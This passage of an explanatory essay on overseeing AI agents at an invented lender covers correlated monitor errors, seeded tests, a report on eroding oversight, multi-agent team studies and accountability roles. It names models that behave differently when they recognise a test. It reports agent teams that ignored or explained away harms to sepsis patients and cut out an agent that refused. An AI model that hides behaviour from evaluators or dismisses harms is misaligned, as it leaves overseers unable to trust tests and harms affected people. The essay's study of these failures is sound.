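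These figures come mostly from quizzes and comparisons of text, so they do not measure how often an agent and its monitor will overlook the same harmful action. A monitor may also have an easier job than the agent, since checking a figure against a payslip is simpler than handling a whole application. But a monitor from a different brand may still make the same mistakes as the agent, and so may a different kind of system. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models that mark work against a set of criteria. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that with three or more monitors, the correlation between each pair does not determine how often all of them fail together. To measure that, the lender has to run the whole set on cases with known answers and count the ones that every monitor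 misses.

### Who monitors the monitor?

If nobody should trust an AI system until another AI system has monitored it, every monitor needs its own monitor, without end. Each extra layer may catch a few more errors, but the gains shrink because the layers tend to miss the same errors, and the last layer is always unchecked.

The usual reply is that the chain can end with evidence that does not depend on any AI system's judgement. Seeded tests, like the cases Apollo planted for Anthropic's classifier, are one source of such evidence. If the lender plants 200 harmful actions and the monitor misses 20, the monitor's miss rate for actions of that kind is probably between 7% and 15%. The lender already knows which actions it planted, so it does not need a second AI to mark the test.

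People can also review a random sample of the actions the monitor cleared, which works well for common mistakes. An officer who reads 100 cleared actions a day will see about one harmful action a day if 1% of them are harmful, but only about one every 100 days if the share is 1 in 10,000. Few people would stay alert that long, so the lender should plant cases in the officer's sample too, to keep the officer attentive and measure how many mistakes the officer misses.

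Other evidence comes from sources that neither the agent nor the monitor controls. Bank statements show whether a payment arrived, applicants complain about letters that make no sense, and a short program can recompute an income from the payslips. Tamper-evident logs can show whether the monitor reviewed each action, which matters because a monitor that is switched off raises no alarms, just like one that finds no problems.

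Together these checks end the regress in practice, though imperfectly. Testers can't plant examples of a kind of harm that no one has thought of, and a random sample may not include any.

#### Checks that may stop working

A more serious objection is that the checks depend on features of AI systems that may disappear. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute published *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, which draws on the research literature and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, governments, universities and non-profits. Its central finding is that current oversight rests on foundations that are likely to erode unless developers act, and that newer methods are not yet mature enough to replace what would be lost. It identifies more than 20 ways in which this could happen, including:

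- Models recognise that someone is testing them and behave differently, which already threatens some audits.
- Models reason in internal numbers instead of readable text, which would remove one of the best sources of evidence.
- Models store memories as numbers that people cannot read, or keep learning while in use, so that a test of last month's version no longer describes this month's.

A seeded test proves little if the lender's AI agent can tell invented applications from real ones, because it may behave well only on the invented ones. The invented applications therefore have to look like the lender's ordinary work, with the same messy scans and spelling mistakes.

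The report collects expert judgements rather than measuring decline, and its ratings cover only the period before AI fully automates AI research. The experts disagreed about some of the main risks, such as whether models that reason in internal numbers will replace today's models. However, OpenAI's Astra is already harder to monitor through its reasoning than an earlier model was.

The Institute recommends that developers combine several methods, keep measuring the properties that each one relies on, and leave the most informative source of evidence out of training so that it remains an independent check. That source should also be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the others. Taylor lists finding out which monitoring methods share failures among the research most worth doing. This is the correlation problem applied to methods instead of models. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning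 and another that reads its summaries could both fail if the agent stopped writing down what it was doing, while a check of bank records would still work.

### Why agents do not reliably correct each other

Another possible way out of the regress is to have agents check one another's work, with none in charge. The evidence for this is discouraging. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on the same tasks. One task was to increase the profits of a regional bank, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending. On average, the teams met business goals better but followed ethical guidelines less closely. If one agent in a team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and continued without it.

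A follow-up study, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), looked for the cause. In one of its tasks, agents built software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 a patient and discharge $500. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. They could not do both, so they had to decide which goal to give up. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even perfect software would have had to treat 27 patients to reach 95%, at an average cost of $1,445 across all 100.

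Software written by a single agent usually protected patients better than software written by a team of one manager and eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and one to five points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a model's capability did not predict how its teams would behave.

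The researchers tried having the manager review all the work, having programmers review each other's, and giving each programmer a dedicated reviewer. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall.

The main explanation on the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present. Agents in teams ran the complete system on real data less often, so they found fewer of its failures. When they found one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. Across the models, the single agent's advantage fell from about 24 percentage points to about 4 once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the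 system, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The link between these steps and the single agent's advantage was weaker for news recommendations.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system, and one programmer became the safety lead, with authority to change any part of it. The lead restored testing and repair, while the specification seems to have made each programmer more cautious.

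These results come only from Anthropic's models. Some also depend on an AI monitor, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and decided whether the agents had noticed or ignored a problem. It had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its decisions, although it had to support them with exact quotations. The gap in safety scores does not depend on these decisions, because the researchers measured it by running the software on test patients.

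Suppose the lender splits its work among an agent that reads payslips, one that calculates debt ratios, one that drafts letters and one that reviews the drafts. All four could do their own jobs well while the system as a whole turned away far too many good borrowers under 25. The lender should make one agent responsible for testing applications from start to finish, and allow it to stop or correct any of the others.

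### Who answers for an automated check

One objection is that accountability cannot be automated. Someone harmed by a decision needs a person or organisation that can explain it, put it right and suffer consequences for getting it wrong. An AI agent acting as safety lead can take responsibility for a problem within a team of agents, but it cannot compensate an applicant, appear in court or lose its job. An organisation that responds to a complaint by saying the monitor approved the decision has not explained it, put it right or accepted any consequences.

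The law may not make that person easy to identify. In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan (2026) argues that emerging liability rules for AI agents assume a single agent, while companies increasingly use systems in which one agent passes work to others, often built by different firms. If the lender's agent, its monitor and the underlying model come from different suppliers, each can blame another, and responsibility is diffused among the companies as well as the agents.

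Defenders of AI oversight reply that people already answer for things they do not do themselves. A bank's head of credit risk answers for a scoring model without calculating any of the scores. A named owner can answer for an automated check in the same way. The owner may not be able to explain why the monitor cleared a particular email, but can be asked why the lender let a monitor with a 10% miss rate approve emails containing payslips, when someone last tested it, and what the lender did after it failed.

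The reply is sound only if the owner has real power. Passi and Singh warn that people assigned to oversee agents can become "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who absorb the blame for failures that others shaped. An officer is in that position if they are officially in charge of the monitor but cannot change its settings, see its test results or turn off the agent. Passi and Singh therefore argue that, besides appointing a responsible person, organisations have to specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its passwords, examine its records, demand a rerun or reject its output, and give those people time for the work.

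For the lender, the arrangement might look like this (all of it invented):

| Matter | Who answers for it | What that person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions the monitor may approve alone | Head of credit risk | Require human approval for any kind of action |
| The monitor's miss rate | Head of model testing, who does not report to the team that runs the agent | Suspend the monitor if it misses more than 10% of planted cases |
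| Daily operation | Duty manager | Stop the agent at once, without asking permission |
| Harm to an applicant | Head of complaints | Reopen the decision and pay compensation |

Splitting the work between four people could again leave no one clearly responsible, so one senior executive should answer for the whole arrangement, including any gaps between the four roles. The lender's contracts should also require its suppliers to provide the logs and test results these people need.

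An applicant whose payslips went to a stranger may still find this unsatisfying, because the executive accepted in advance that the monitor would miss some leaks. But the lender accepts a similar risk when it hires loan officers, who also make mistakes. In both cases, it owes the applicant an honest account of what happened, a remedy, and a person with the power to provide them.
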